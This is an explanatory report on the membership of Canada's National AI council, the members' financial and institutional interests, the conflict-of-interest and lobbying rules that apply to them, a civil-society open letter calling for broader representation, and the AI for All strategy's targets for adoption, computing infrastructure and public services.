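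Under a second rule, members qualify if they have ever invested professionally or run a company. Agrawal, Fidler, Graham, Jacobs, Pichette, Pitfield, Vachon and Zatlyn clearly do, which makes eight. Lamarre is a ninth if running McKinsey's Canadian business counts, as it probably should. A looser version that includes founders would add Bengio as a tenth, since he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that the American software firm ServiceNow later bought. Only Hadfield, Pisano and Thomas remain, and two of them have business ties, Hadfield at Google and Thomas on the Electra board.

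This rule counts business experience that members' main posts don't reveal, but it treats very different careers as the same. Jacobs invests in AI companies for a living, whereas Bengio's involvement with his company ended years ago and he now runs a non-profit. Most members have first-hand business experience by this rule, but that doesn't establish that they will put business first.

Only Bengio and Hadfield qualify under a third rule, which counts people whose main work is AI safety or governance. Thomas has dealt with threats to national security, and Pitfield's biography mentions AI and democratic participation, but neither has worked mainly on the risks of AI. Two out of 13 is a small share for a council whose mandate includes safety and democracy as well as growth. But Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI scientists, and Carney may give his opinion on a dangerous system more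 weight than the opinions of several investors. If the council votes or looks for consensus, however, the two specialists will need to persuade people who mostly come from other fields.

For its October open letter, AI by All sorted the members by their primary sectors and perspectives and found substantial representation from government, academia, finance, technology, AI research and consulting. This method is close to the first rule and has the same difficulty with people who belong to several sectors. Its finding that no member clearly represents civil society is better supported, because none of the 13 has a main post in a community organization.

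### The members and the promise in the release

The launch release promised "Canada's leading thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants, and international experts". Carney kept that promise most clearly with researchers and investors. Bengio and Fidler are prominent computer scientists, and Graham and Jacobs manage or raise money on a scale few other Canadians could match.

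Carney also named three entrepreneurs, all of whom sold technology. Fidler leads a young AI company, Zatlyn co-founded a large internet company, and Pitfield built a data firm. No member's main job is running a farm, factory or small shop that is deciding whether AI is worth the money. Lamarre and Agrawal have studied that decision, and Vachon's former bank lent to many such businesses, but Carney will have to hear from their owners outside the council.

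The promised public servants are harder to identify among the members. In Canada the term normally means the permanent, non-partisan staff of departments and agencies. Thomas was one for decades but has retired. Pitfield worked for the prime minister as political staff and now sits in Parliament. Pichette is the only member who currently runs part of the government, and he joined it recently from venture capital. No serving deputy minister is a member, so apart from Pichette and the PCO team, the council has little current experience of how departments would carry out its ideas.

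The council has international experts only in a loose sense. Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins, Lamarre teaches at MIT, and Zatlyn's company is based in San Francisco, but all three have strong Canadian ties. Hadfield directed an institute in Toronto, Lamarre studied at McGill and ran McKinsey's Canadian business, and Riehl describes Zatlyn as Canadian. They know how American universities and companies work, which is useful because so much of the AI industry is in the United States. But none of the 13 members has a main post in Europe or Asia, although AI for All devotes a pillar to international partnerships.

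## Members' interests and the groups left out

Carney's launch release promises "independent" advice but does not define the word. Eleven of the 13 members hold no post in the government or Parliament, so most can disagree with a minister without risking their main job. But several of them run organizations that receive federal money or could gain from policies the council will advise on. Riehl attributed the description to the government, writing that it "claims" the advice will be independent.

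A member has an interest of this kind if the member, or the member's organization, could be better off if the government made one decision rather than another. Having such an interest is not misconduct, and there is no evidence that any member has misused a seat on the council.

### Organizations that receive public money

The largest known sum concerns Bengio. On 16 September 2026, sixteen days before Carney named the council, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit lab, according to LawZero (2026). The headline of Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) omits that this is a maximum. The figure combines both countries' funding, and Canada's share is unclear. The Globe and Mail had reported in February that more than $100 million from Ottawa was under discussion, but the final amount may be different.

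The commitment followed months of talks. In February, Solomon said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. By July, its co-president, Sam Ramadori, was seeking federal support for growth and computing power, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. It will set up the computing with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

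The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* put the lab's earlier fundraising at more than US$35 million, or about C$48 million. If the two governments pay the full $300 million, they will have given roughly six times that amount. Unless private donors have since given far more, LawZero will depend mainly on public money.

Some of the council's advice could affect LawZero's finances. Advice to spend more on safety research could bring the lab further grants, and advice on sovereign infrastructure could change what it pays for computing. Patriquin reported that LawZero is also developing commercial products, probably starting with a guardrail that other companies could attach to their AI models. If the council recommended such guardrails for AI agents in government, LawZero could become a supplier.

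Bengio called for such safeguards before his lab, LawZero, had federal backing, and he would very likely still do so without it. LawZero has no shareholders who could profit. The more realistic concern may be that the funding softens his criticism of the government. A scientist whose lab depends on the government has a reason to hold back when he thinks its policy is reckless, even if nobody threatens the grant.

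Pisano has a similar interest. Mila, which she runs, has received federal money since the 2017 strategy, and BetaKit has reported that Mila was negotiating new federal funding after taking on an open-source AI file. LawZero started inside Mila and still works from its headquarters. Two of the 13 members therefore have closely related interests in federal support for AI research in Montreal. Fidler and Hadfield are connected to the Vector Institute in Toronto, a competing recipient of federal money.

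Agrawal's start-up program, Creative Destruction Lab, also receives federal money. In February 2026, Solomon announced that FedDev Ontario, the federal development agency for southern Ontario, was investing in the lab's new defence program (Creative Destruction Lab, 2026). Solomon is responsible for that agency as well as for AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy to strengthen security, create prosperity* (2026) mentions nearly $7 million for defence technologies on the day of the announcement, though some of it may have gone to other recipients.

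Jacobs is linked to public money through Cohere, a company in the portfolio of his firm, Radical Ventures. In December 2024 the federal government announced a $240 million investment in Cohere to expand its computing capacity, according to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The government finalized the deal in March 2025. Radical invested early in Cohere, so anything that makes Cohere more valuable also benefits Radical and its investors. Cohere is also one of the companies LawZero hopes to work with.

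### Interests in future policy

Fidler's company, Veeda AI, has no known federal funding. It could still gain from the council's advice, because AI for All aims to support young AI companies like it that need a lot of computing and capital. Radical is one of Veeda's backers, so Fidler and Jacobs share an interest in its success.

Vachon's clearest interest is in infrastructure. He chairs BCE, whose subsidiary Bell Canada launched a data centre business called Bell AI Fabric in 2025. Under a strict definition of "sovereign" infrastructure, the government would favour Canadian operators, and only a few of those are large. Zatlyn has the opposite interest because Cloudflare, an American company, would do better under a looser definition that lets foreign firms supply Canadian departments if they meet certain conditions.

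Lamarre sits on the boards of WSP, which does engineering for large building projects, and NTT Data, which sells technology services. He also advises the consulting firm McKinsey. Canada's Auditor General counted 97 federal contracts, worth $209 million, awarded to McKinsey between 2011 and early 2023. A program to help companies or departments adopt AI would create more work for such firms, even if its designers did not have them in mind.

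Graham's position is different, because CPP Investments doesn't depend on federal grants. But it invests in data centres, so federal guarantees or tax breaks for these projects could raise its returns. Graham would also have good reason to object, on behalf of the fund's contributors, if the council suggested pressing pension funds to invest more in Canada.

Pichette and Pitfield have ties to the government. Pichette heads Digital Transformation Canada, which will need a budget and a mandate. Because the council is to advise on "government transformation", he could end up recommending work for his own agency. In 2025, as a member of the AI Strategy Task Force, he also recommended that Canada announce that it intends to become the world's cheapest provider of safe data centre infrastructure. To outsiders, Pitfield appears to have less to gain financially, but he was Carney's principal secretary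 and owes him his Senate seat.

The bluntest criticism came from Adam Coleman, who writes a political newsletter. In *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, Coleman (2026) argued that the same circle writes the AI plan, advises on it and then gets the contracts. Some of his facts are well supported, including Radical's US$4 billion fund and the task force seats of Agrawal and Pichette. He takes others second-hand from a video, including the claims that Lamarre sits on the board of the AI company Coveo and that the federal government backed Agrawal's venture fund. He cites no document for either claim, and he does not show that any member has won a contract because of the council.

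The case for appointing such people is still strong. Someone who has never financed an AI company will struggle to judge why Canadian ones sell themselves to foreign buyers, and officials designing a data centre program need to hear from people who have paid for a data centre. In a small country, almost everyone with that knowledge works for, invests in or receives grants from the organizations concerned. Carney could have found 13 people without such interests, but they would probably have known less about the industry.

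Members' interests also partly offset each other. Vachon and Zatlyn would disagree about foreign suppliers, and Bengio may want limits on AI agents that Jacobs's companies would prefer to avoid. Members' interests offset each other less on total government spending on AI. Researchers want grants, investors want growth capital, and infrastructure companies want customers, so most members would gain from a larger budget. None of them represents a competing use of the money, such as nursing or housing.

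### Which rules apply to part-time advisers

The Conflict of Interest Act applies to "public office holders", including ministers, their political staff and most people whom cabinet appoints by order in council. They must not use their position to further private interests, and must withdraw from discussions and decisions in which they would have a conflict. Ministers, full-time cabinet appointees and some others must also report their assets to the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, sell their shares in listed companies or place them in a blind trust, and give up most outside jobs and directorships.

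How much of the Act applies to council members depends on how Carney appointed them. If cabinet appointed them by order, the basic duties apply, but part-time appointees without an annual salary are exempt from the stricter ones. If Carney invited them to join, the Act probably does not apply to most of them. It covers "ministerial advisers", paid or unpaid, only if they hold a position in a minister's office, whereas council members get their support from the PCO. In either case, Jacobs could keep running Radical and Vachon could keep chairing BCE, and no one would have to publish a list of their investments.

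Pichette is probably under the stricter duties, since cabinet normally appoints the heads of federal agencies. Carney, who receives the council's advice, certainly is, so he is under tighter public rules than most of its members. In July 2025 the commissioner published a screen under which two senior officials keep him out of matters involving Brookfield, the investment company he used to chair.

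The Lobbying Act requires people to register if they are paid to communicate with public office holders about matters such as policies, grants or contracts. Companies register their own employees' lobbying once it takes up a significant part of someone's duties. Registration makes lobbying visible but does not forbid it, so a registered member could still recommend a policy that helps his firm. It's also unclear when advice at a council meeting would count as lobbying. Jacobs would presumably be speaking as a member if he described the market in general, but he would be speaking for his firm if he asked an official afterwards to invest in one of Radical's companies.

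Council members may also be the targets of lobbying. The Lobbying Act's definition of a public office holder includes people whom a minister appoints to "any office or body", which seems to cover council members. If so, a lobbyist hired to influence Lamarre's view of a federal program would have to register. But lobbyists must file monthly reports of individual conversations only for a narrower group, including ministers, senators and top officials. Those reports would therefore include an arranged call to Pitfield but not one to Lamarre.

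The Act also bars former senior officials and political staff from most paid lobbying for five years after they leave. Thomas retired as national security adviser in 2024, so she generally can't lobby federal officials for clients of her public affairs firm until 2029, though she can advise those clients. Pitfield is under the same kind of ban because he worked in the PMO.

As a senator, Pitfield must also follow the Ethics and Conflict of Interest Code for Senators. It lets senators run businesses and sit on boards, but they must disclose their interests to the Senate Ethics Officer, who publishes a summary. A senator with a private interest in a matter before the Senate must declare it and stay out of the debate and vote. Those procedures cover Senate proceedings, not meetings of a prime minister's council. The code's general ban on furthering private interests might apply to Pitfield's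 work on the council if that work counts as part of his duties as a senator.

The PCO could fill the gap in these rules by writing its own, but by 6 December 2026 it had apparently not published any for the council on disclosing interests or withdrawing from discussions. Members may have signed private declarations when Carney appointed them. Those would help officials spot a conflict, but people outside the government could not check whether a member with an interest had withdrawn from a discussion.

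### A worked example: the growth fund

Suppose Carney asks the council how to invest the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. Jacobs is an obvious person to ask because he manages AI investments and is raising a fund many times larger, but he also has a financial interest in several of the possible answers.

| How the government might invest | Likely effect on a private AI fund |
|---|---|
| Alongside private investors, in the same companies | Raises the value of companies the fund already owns |
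| Through private funds | Brings new capital and fees to the managers it selects |
| In companies that private investors avoid | Little direct effect |
| Only in companies that promise to keep their head office in Canada | May put off foreign buyers and lower sale prices |

The first option might work as follows, using made-up numbers. A private fund owns 15 percent of a company that investors value at $400 million. Federal money in the next round of financing raises demand for the shares, and investors value the company at $500 million before counting the new investment. The fund's stake has grown from $60 million to $75 million. Venture capital managers commonly keep about a fifth of their fund's profits, so if the fund later sold at that price, they would receive about $3 million of the $15 million gain.

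That first option could still be the best policy. Private investors who risk their own money have a reason to choose companies carefully, and following them may protect taxpayers better than letting officials pick. Jacobs might recommend the option for that reason. But someone who only wanted to raise the value of their own portfolio would recommend it too, so Carney needs to know about Jacobs's interest and also hear from someone without one.

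The Conflict of Interest Act would not clearly resolve this question even if it applied. Its definition of a private interest excludes an interest in decisions "of general application" or in those that affect someone as part of a broad class. Advice on the fund's general design might fall under these exclusions, while advice to invest in Cohere almost certainly would not. But a rule on how the fund buys into late-stage AI companies could be worded generally and still mainly affect a handful of investors.

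Asking everyone with an interest to leave would also create a problem, because almost nobody who remained would have run an investment fund. Under a strict approach, Jacobs would leave, as would Agrawal, who co-founded an investment firm, Fidler, whose company is backed by Radical, Graham, because CPP Investments might invest in the same deals, and Vachon, who works in private equity. Pichette might have to join them if he kept any investments from his time in venture capital. The remaining seven members would include two of the world's leading thinkers on AI safety.

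A workable compromise would be for Jacobs to explain how the market works and answer questions, then leave before the others settle on a recommendation. The council could disclose his interest in its written advice and identify which points came from him. The PCO could also ask an economist without investments in the field to review the draft. That would keep most of his knowledge while reducing his influence over the result.

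### The open letter from AI by All

AI by All's main complaint is that some people have no seat on the council, a problem that disclosure rules would not solve. Its October 2026 open letter, addressed to Carney, Solomon, Joly and the council's members, acknowledges the members' expertise in building organizations, raising money and managing technological change. It also welcomes the government's recognition that AI affects democracy, work and public services. But it argues that these issues also require knowledge of social policy, mental health, the environment and how inequality becomes entrenched, and that this knowledge "is not yet at the table."

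In its 16-page visual analysis of the members, the campaign found nobody clearly designated to represent civil society, such as charities, community groups and advocacy organizations. According to the letter, the launch announcement also identifies no dedicated representatives of Indigenous peoples, labour, disability communities, young people or "equity-seeking" groups, a Canadian term for groups that face discrimination or barriers to equal treatment.

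The analysis considers members' roles rather than their identities. A member may have a disability or belong to an equity-seeking group without having been appointed to speak for others who do, so the finding is harder to dismiss by pointing to individual members' backgrounds. Someone with a disability who runs a technology company knows some of the barriers firsthand, but a disability organization hears from thousands of people and can ask them what they think of a proposal.

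The letter asks the government to change the council's membership and governance. It treats Indigenous participation separately from that of other groups, proposing that the government work out the arrangements on a "Nation-to-Nation basis" with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organizations. The letter bases this on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognizes Aboriginal and treaty rights, and on the federal law that commits Canada to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

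This demand goes further than asking for a seat on the council. An Indigenous expert appointed by Carney would advise him as an individual and could not consent to anything on behalf of a First Nation. That limit could matter when the council discusses data centres, which need land, water and electricity, sometimes in areas where Indigenous peoples hold rights. Canadian courts already require governments to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm those rights. The council's advice comes earlier, while the government is still deciding what kind of project it wants, and may not trigger that duty.

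The letter demands "meaningful representation" on the council for nine kinds of group: unions and other labour bodies, young people, disability communities, equity-seeking groups, human rights organizations, independent media, non-profits, civil society in general, and organizations that work directly with people affected by AI. It also calls for their role to be permanent and structured, so that the government consults them before making major decisions. It cites the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the 30-day consultation of 2025 as efforts that did not earn Canadians' trust.

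It is unclear how many people and organizations support these demands. The letter is written on behalf of "the undersigned", but the signature counter on the campaign's website shows zero in a copy of the page from 14 October. The counter may have failed to load. Without a reliable number or a list of names, the letter is better evidence of what its organizers want than of how many Canadians agree with them.

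Coleman similarly objected that the council has no union leader, nurse, trucker or warehouse worker, although such people may lose their jobs to AI. He also complained that most of the members who live in Canada come from Ontario and Quebec. He wants the government to add workers or close the council, and to publish every conflict of interest.

### Whether other bodies represent these groups

The government had apparently not replied publicly to the letter by 6 December. It could answer that the council is only one of several sources of advice. ISED describes the council as complementing the existing advisory bodies, and BNN Bloomberg counted it as at least the fourth AI advisory council the Liberals have appointed, after groups on labour and culture. In November the government named the 14 members of the Culture Council, who will advise on AI in the arts, according to BetaKit's *Feds establish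 AI advisory council for culture* (2026).

This argument has some merit. A union would probably have more influence on a body devoted to labour than as one of 14 members of a council that also discusses data centres and defence. A small group of experts can also examine issues in more depth than a large assembly can. Giving a seat to each of the nine kinds of group listed in the letter would expand the council from 13 members to 22, not counting any Indigenous representatives. One person could represent several of these kinds of group, but different disability or youth organizations may not accept a single spokesperson.

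The answer is weaker when an issue involves several fields, which is the main reason Carney gave for having a council of his own. If the members discuss a subsidy for companies that adopt AI, Lamarre may explain how firms can reorganize, and Agrawal may explain where the gains will come from. A union representative would be more likely to ask how many people the subsidized firms expect to lay off, and a disability advocate might ask whether the firms' hiring software can recognize what applicants with speech impairments say. The labour group could raise layoffs in its own report, but Carney might receive that report months later, or not at all.

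The government has also included some of these groups before. Critics called the 2025 AI Strategy Task Force "industry-dominated", but Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* noted that it included people from a large public sector union and the First Nations Technology Council. The task force had 28 members, about twice as many as the National Council, so size may explain part of the difference.

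Carney could address some of the criticism without adding permanent members. He could invite a union economist to the meeting on adoption subsidies, for example, or send a draft recommendation to disability groups before accepting it. His release allows for bringing in outside experts. But Carney and the PCO would decide when to invite people, and a guest at one meeting couldn't easily object when the subject returned at the next.

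## Advice on adoption, Canadian companies, computing and public services

Before Carney named the council, the government had set targets or committed money for most of the council's economic mandate. The members can still influence who gets the money, on what terms, and how the government measures success.

### Adoption by businesses

To get from 12 percent of businesses in mid-2025 to the target of 60 percent by 2034, AI adoption would have to grow by about 5.3 percentage points a year. In June 2026 this looked very ambitious, because ISED reported in the strategy that only 14.5 percent of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026.

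In spring 2026, 19.2 percent of Canadian firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2 percent in 2025 and 6.1 percent in 2024, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The agency released this figure a week after Carney launched the strategy, so the strategy's 12 percent baseline went out of date almost immediately. To meet the government's target of 60 percent by 2034, the share now has to rise by 5.1 points a year. It rose by 6.1 points in 2025 and 7.0 points in 2026. If that pace lasts, Canada will reach 60 percent in 2032, two years early.

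The 14.5 percent forecast was always unreliable. It comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), which reports firms' plans for the next 12 months. ISED's wording suggests that 14.5 percent was the total share of firms expected to use AI. Li and Liu, in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, describe it as an additional 14.5 percent, which would have brought the total to nearly 27 percent. The actual share fell between the two. In the 2024 edition of its analysis, Statistics Canada had also warned that it surveys different businesses each quarter, so plans can't be directly compared with later use.

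Keeping up the recent pace will get harder. In the 2026 survey, 40.0 percent of businesses answered that AI is not relevant to them. The government can reach its 60 percent target only if every other business adopts AI or some of these owners change their minds. Some probably will, if only because software companies keep adding AI to ordinary products such as accounting programs. But even in information and cultural industries, the leading sector, only 42.3 percent of firms use AI. The share is 9.2 percent in construction, 7.9 percent in wholesale trade and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting.

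LIFT, the Business Development Bank's $500 million financing program, does little about this. It existed before AI for All, according to the law firm BCF. Financing helps a firm that wants AI but can't afford it, and only 10.6 percent of businesses named cost as a barrier. Businesses in information and cultural industries named it most often, at 23.6 percent, so LIFT could lend mainly to the industries that are already ahead.

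The other $500 million expands the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, through which regional development agencies support firms that use or sell AI. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so raising adoption by another 41 percentage points would mean over 400,000 more businesses using AI. The two programs' $1 billion, divided evenly among them, would give each less than $2,500. Most firms will therefore have to adopt AI without federal help, as most recent adopters presumably did.

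The council could usefully advise officials on which firms to help adopt AI. Supporting firms that are already interested would raise the adoption rate quickly, but many of them would have adopted AI anyway. Officials could instead pay advisers to visit builders, wholesalers and farmers. An adviser might learn that a contractor spends two evenings a week estimating jobs, and test whether AI does it faster. These visits would reach fewer firms per dollar, but more of those firms would not have tried AI on their own.

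Members could also ask what counts as adoption under the target. The 12 percent baseline counts firms that use AI to produce goods or services, but elsewhere ISED describes the goal as 60 percent of businesses having "adopted AI tools". ISED also reports that nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI, so Canada would already be close to its target if experiments counted.

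ISED also puts AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms at about 8 percent, which doesn't fit the 12 percent baseline. These firms make up 99 percent of all businesses, so even if every large company used AI, the overall share would be about 9 percent. The two figures must therefore come from different measures or periods. From 2027, Statistics Canada will publish new data on how firms use AI. The government could settle on one definition of adoption before then, and perhaps add a target for what firms gain from AI.

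### Growth and jobs

ISED expects the strategy to help raise GDP by 3 percent, "representing nearly $200 billion". Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3 percent of a single year's GDP is about $100 billion, roughly half that amount. The $200 billion may be a total for several years. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) mentioned the sum alongside a five-year period in its launch release, which would fit, but neither document includes the calculation.

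It is also unclear how much of this growth the strategy is supposed to cause. ISED cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", which compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent over five years. If Canadians worked the same number of hours, the economy could therefore grow by 3 percent without the strategy.

The jobs target has a similar problem. ISED promises "up to" 250,000 new jobs by 2031 in its list of outcomes but projects "over" 250,000 in the chapter on skills, so the same number is both a maximum and a minimum. Neither projection accounts for job losses. Wealth Professional's *Carney launches Canada's AI for All strategy* mentions the growth target alongside the prospect that more than half a million jobs could be lost first.

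ISED separately promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people. Half of these would come from student placements and Canada Summer Jobs, which are mostly temporary. ISED doesn't explain whether the 90,000 count toward the 250,000. The council could ask the government to publish its method and an estimate of net job gains, because without them a minister in 2031 could credit the strategy with almost any growth.

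### Canadian companies

AI for All has no numerical targets for national champions, such as how many companies should grow, how large they should become or how many should stay in Canada. ISED reports that nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with their headquarters abroad, and the council could propose a target for reducing that share.

The government used to support technology companies mostly through grants, loans and money for private venture funds, according to Scott (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. Buying shares through the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is therefore a new approach. The Canada Strong Fund, a new $25 billion sovereign wealth fund, may invest in the same companies. According to ISED, investors put $3.1 billion of venture capital into Canadian AI in 2025, so the growth fund equals about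 two months of investment at that rate.

Two critics Scott quotes doubt that the government should be choosing companies at all. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, feared "strange and counterproductive incentives" and doubted that the prospect of a federal shareholder would encourage firms to grow in Canada. Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the think tank Build Canada, objected that the plan makes the government a venture capitalist when it should be freeing private investors to back Canadian companies.

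The government wants to keep companies in Canada, but owning shares may not achieve that. If it paid $50 million for 10 percent of a company and an American buyer later offered $2 billion for the whole firm, the federal stake would be worth $200 million. A 10 percent shareholder usually can't stop a sale that the others want, so taxpayers would make $150 million but Canada would lose the company. The government could demand a veto when it invests, but other investors would then pay less for their shares because the shares would be harder to sell.

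The council could therefore usefully advise on the terms of each investment. For example, it could recommend a veto only for companies whose loss would harm national security, and accept that others may leave. It could also recommend lighter conditions, such as keeping research in Canada for some years after a sale.

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is the most prominent candidate for support. Its customers include governments and businesses that handle sensitive data. ISED promises to keep "homegrown foundation model capabilities" in Canada and help sell them abroad. Foundation models are general AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The strategy includes no new money for Cohere beyond the $240 million from 2024.

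The government may help Cohere more by buying its software than by buying its shares. ISED wants the government to be an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders bring in revenue and reassure other customers. BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* quotes Lee Reynolds, who works with start-ups, as saying that growth capital combined with government orders is "exactly what" start-ups need. But if the government owned part of Cohere and also bought its software, it would have a financial reason to choose Cohere even when a competitor had a better product.

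ISED's main argument for a Canadian supplier is that dependence on foreign models gives other countries leverage, especially over sensitive government and defence work. That is a good reason to have a Canadian model available for such work, but a much weaker reason to use one for summarizing public reports. The council could help by identifying the uses for which a Canadian model is worth a higher price or lower performance.

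The budget of 5 November 2026 added a different kind of support, a tax break called the Canada Growth Incentive. McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*, reported that it responds to entrepreneurs who wanted an answer to an American program. The US program lets founders and early investors avoid tax on much of their profit when they sell shares in qualifying small companies. Such a tax break lets private investors choose the companies, which is closer to what Hargreaves wanted. However, it rewards people who would have invested anyway, and the US version doesn't require them to put their profits into another start-up. In AI for All, ISED had promised to look for ways to encourage such reinvestment.

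### Computing

The industry measures data centres by how much electricity they can draw. ISED cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030, though it cautions that estimates vary. The partnerships it was finalizing in June would provide 0.85 GW by then, about 15 percent of the estimated need. They could eventually grow to 2.3 GW, or 42 percent, with tens of billions of dollars in investment.

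Both figures are far above Canada's current AI data centre capacity, which is about 300 MW according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). The government wants a Canadian alternative to foreign providers, but ISED still expects large foreign cloud companies to provide much of the rest of the 5.5 GW and welcomes their investment where Canadians benefit.

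#### Canadian soil and foreign control

A data centre in Quebec can still be under foreign control. If an American company operates it, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use legal orders to obtain data that the company controls, even when the data is in Canada. The company could also cut off a customer because the US government told it to. ISED therefore wants sovereign infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law.

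Control has several layers, and a project can be Canadian in one and foreign in the next.

| What is Canadian | What may still be foreign |
|---|---|
| The site and its electricity | The company that owns the building |
| The owner of the building | The cloud company that rents it and holds the data |
| The cloud company | The chips and software it depends on |
| The cloud company and its software | The customers who buy most of the capacity |

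No Canadian project can avoid the third problem entirely, because factories abroad make almost all advanced chips, as ISED acknowledges. The fourth problem matters to start-ups, because a fully Canadian data centre does not help them if it rents all its space to a foreign company with better credit.

The council could advise on how strictly to define "sovereign". A definition that required Canadian software might exclude almost every provider, while one that required only a Canadian address would change nothing. Medical records or military data may need tighter rules than a computer game, so a single definition for every purpose would probably be a mistake.

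#### The Compute Access Fund

The government already has to apply a definition in the Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the cost when smaller companies rent computing to develop AI. AI for All added $700 million to the fund's original $300 million. On 26 November 2026, Solomon raised the share the fund will cover from about 67 percent to as much as 80 percent for companies that use a Canadian-owned provider, BetaKit reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). The limit for other providers is 50 percent.

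This gives start-ups a very strong incentive to use Canadian-owned providers. If a foreign provider charges $1 million, the start-up pays half, or $500,000. It would pay only a fifth of a Canadian-owned provider's bill, so that provider could charge up to $2.5 million before the start-up was worse off. At that price, the government would pay $2 million, compared with $500,000 if the start-up used the foreign provider. Under the earlier rate, the Canadian-owned provider could have charged only about $1.5 million before the start-up was worse off.

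Competition should keep real prices well below that level, and officials can refuse to cover inflated costs. But Canadian-owned capacity is scarce, and adding more takes years. In the meantime, some of the extra subsidy could go into higher prices. Solomon argues that the added demand will encourage investors to build. The council could recommend that the government publish what the fund pays per unit of computing, which would show whether prices are rising.

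The fund had committed more than $118 million to 89 companies by late November, an average of about $1.3 million each. At that average, the full $1 billion would support about 750 companies. Recipients must have fewer than 500 employees and be developing AI products, so companies that only want to use AI don't qualify. The new round is for health and life sciences projects.

#### The 500-megawatt promise

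In the November budget, the government also promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 MW of sovereign computing. It plans to use "backstops and offtake agreements". A backstop is a guarantee that covers a loss if a buyer can't pay, and an offtake agreement is a promise, made before a project is built, to buy its output.

These tools address a problem that Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, described to BetaKit as "chicken-and-egg". Developers need long commitments from customers before banks will finance construction, but start-ups need computing before they can grow large enough to make credible commitments. Developers therefore prefer big foreign customers. The government appears to plan to group start-ups together and guarantee their purchases, though it has not settled the details.

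Under the guarantee, if a start-up agrees to rent $10 million of computing a year for five years and fails after two, the government must find another tenant or pay the remaining $30 million. While AI is booming, a new tenant is easy to find and the guarantee costs little. If the boom ends, many start-ups may fail at the same time as demand for the computing they rented collapses. The council could recommend a ceiling on the government's total exposure and rules for deciding which start-ups may join.

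Mullin called 500 MW reasonable because demand may be much higher by 2028 or 2029. He helped design Canada's $2 billion computing strategy, so he is knowledgeable but hardly neutral. It is unclear whether the 500 MW is part of the 850 MW that ISED mentioned in June or additional to it. Bell alone plans a 1.2 GW data centre in Saskatchewan, more than twice what the budget promised.

ISED gives neither a cost nor a site for the public supercomputer, which it wants to build by 2031 for researchers and smaller companies.

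Electricity may limit all these plans, because ISED describes the power now available for large AI projects as limited. The government proposes to spend $52 billion more on electrification and aims to double capacity by 2050, according to Reevely (2026) in *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*. ISED expects to need 5.5 GW for AI by 2030. In the meantime, data centres may have to compete for power with homes and factories. In September the government published principles under which data centres should protect electricity customers from higher bills, limit water use, and bring local benefits and strategic value, as Kervin (2026) reported in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*. The council could advise on which projects should get power first when there isn't enough for all.

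### Public services

In June, ISED assigned speeding up AI in government to an "Office of Digital Transformation". On 3 September, Carney instead launched a larger body, Digital Transformation Canada, headed by Pichette. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it will combine Shared Services Canada (which runs much of the government's shared technology), the Canadian Digital Service (which helps departments build online services) and parts of other departments. Joël Lightbound, the minister in charge of government transformation and procurement, is responsible for it. Advice on public-sector AI will therefore often concern both him and Solomon.

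ISED set no numerical target for public services, such as shorter waits for benefits or fewer errors. The November budget includes $1 billion for a Government Transformation Fund and $21.8 million for fellowships that bring in outside experts. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) describes the $1 billion as money for adopting AI. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) describes it more broadly as money for information technology projects and notes that the government had given no further details. Under the broader description, the money could go to replacing an old payment system as well as to AI projects such as adding a chatbot to a website.

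The council could advise on how to choose these projects. One option is to start with services where delays hurt people most and set a target for each, such as halving the time it takes to process a disability benefit. Another is to start with internal paperwork, where mistakes do less harm and staff can learn what works. Since Pichette's agency will probably carry out many of them, the other members would be better placed to judge whether the projects succeeded.

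#### Doubts about delivery

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, called the agency Carney's "13th new bureaucracy" in a party statement. She also noted that Pichette had given the maximum legal donation to Carney's leadership campaign. The "new bureaucracy" criticism is only partly fair, because the agency absorbs existing bodies. The donation raises a reasonable question about patronage but has no bearing on whether Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, can run a technology agency.

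GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada* argues that a merged agency needs both the reliability of a large infrastructure operator and the speed of a good delivery team. Shared Services Canada has experience with reliability and the Canadian Digital Service with speed, but in a merger the larger organization could easily impose its slower procedures on the smaller one.

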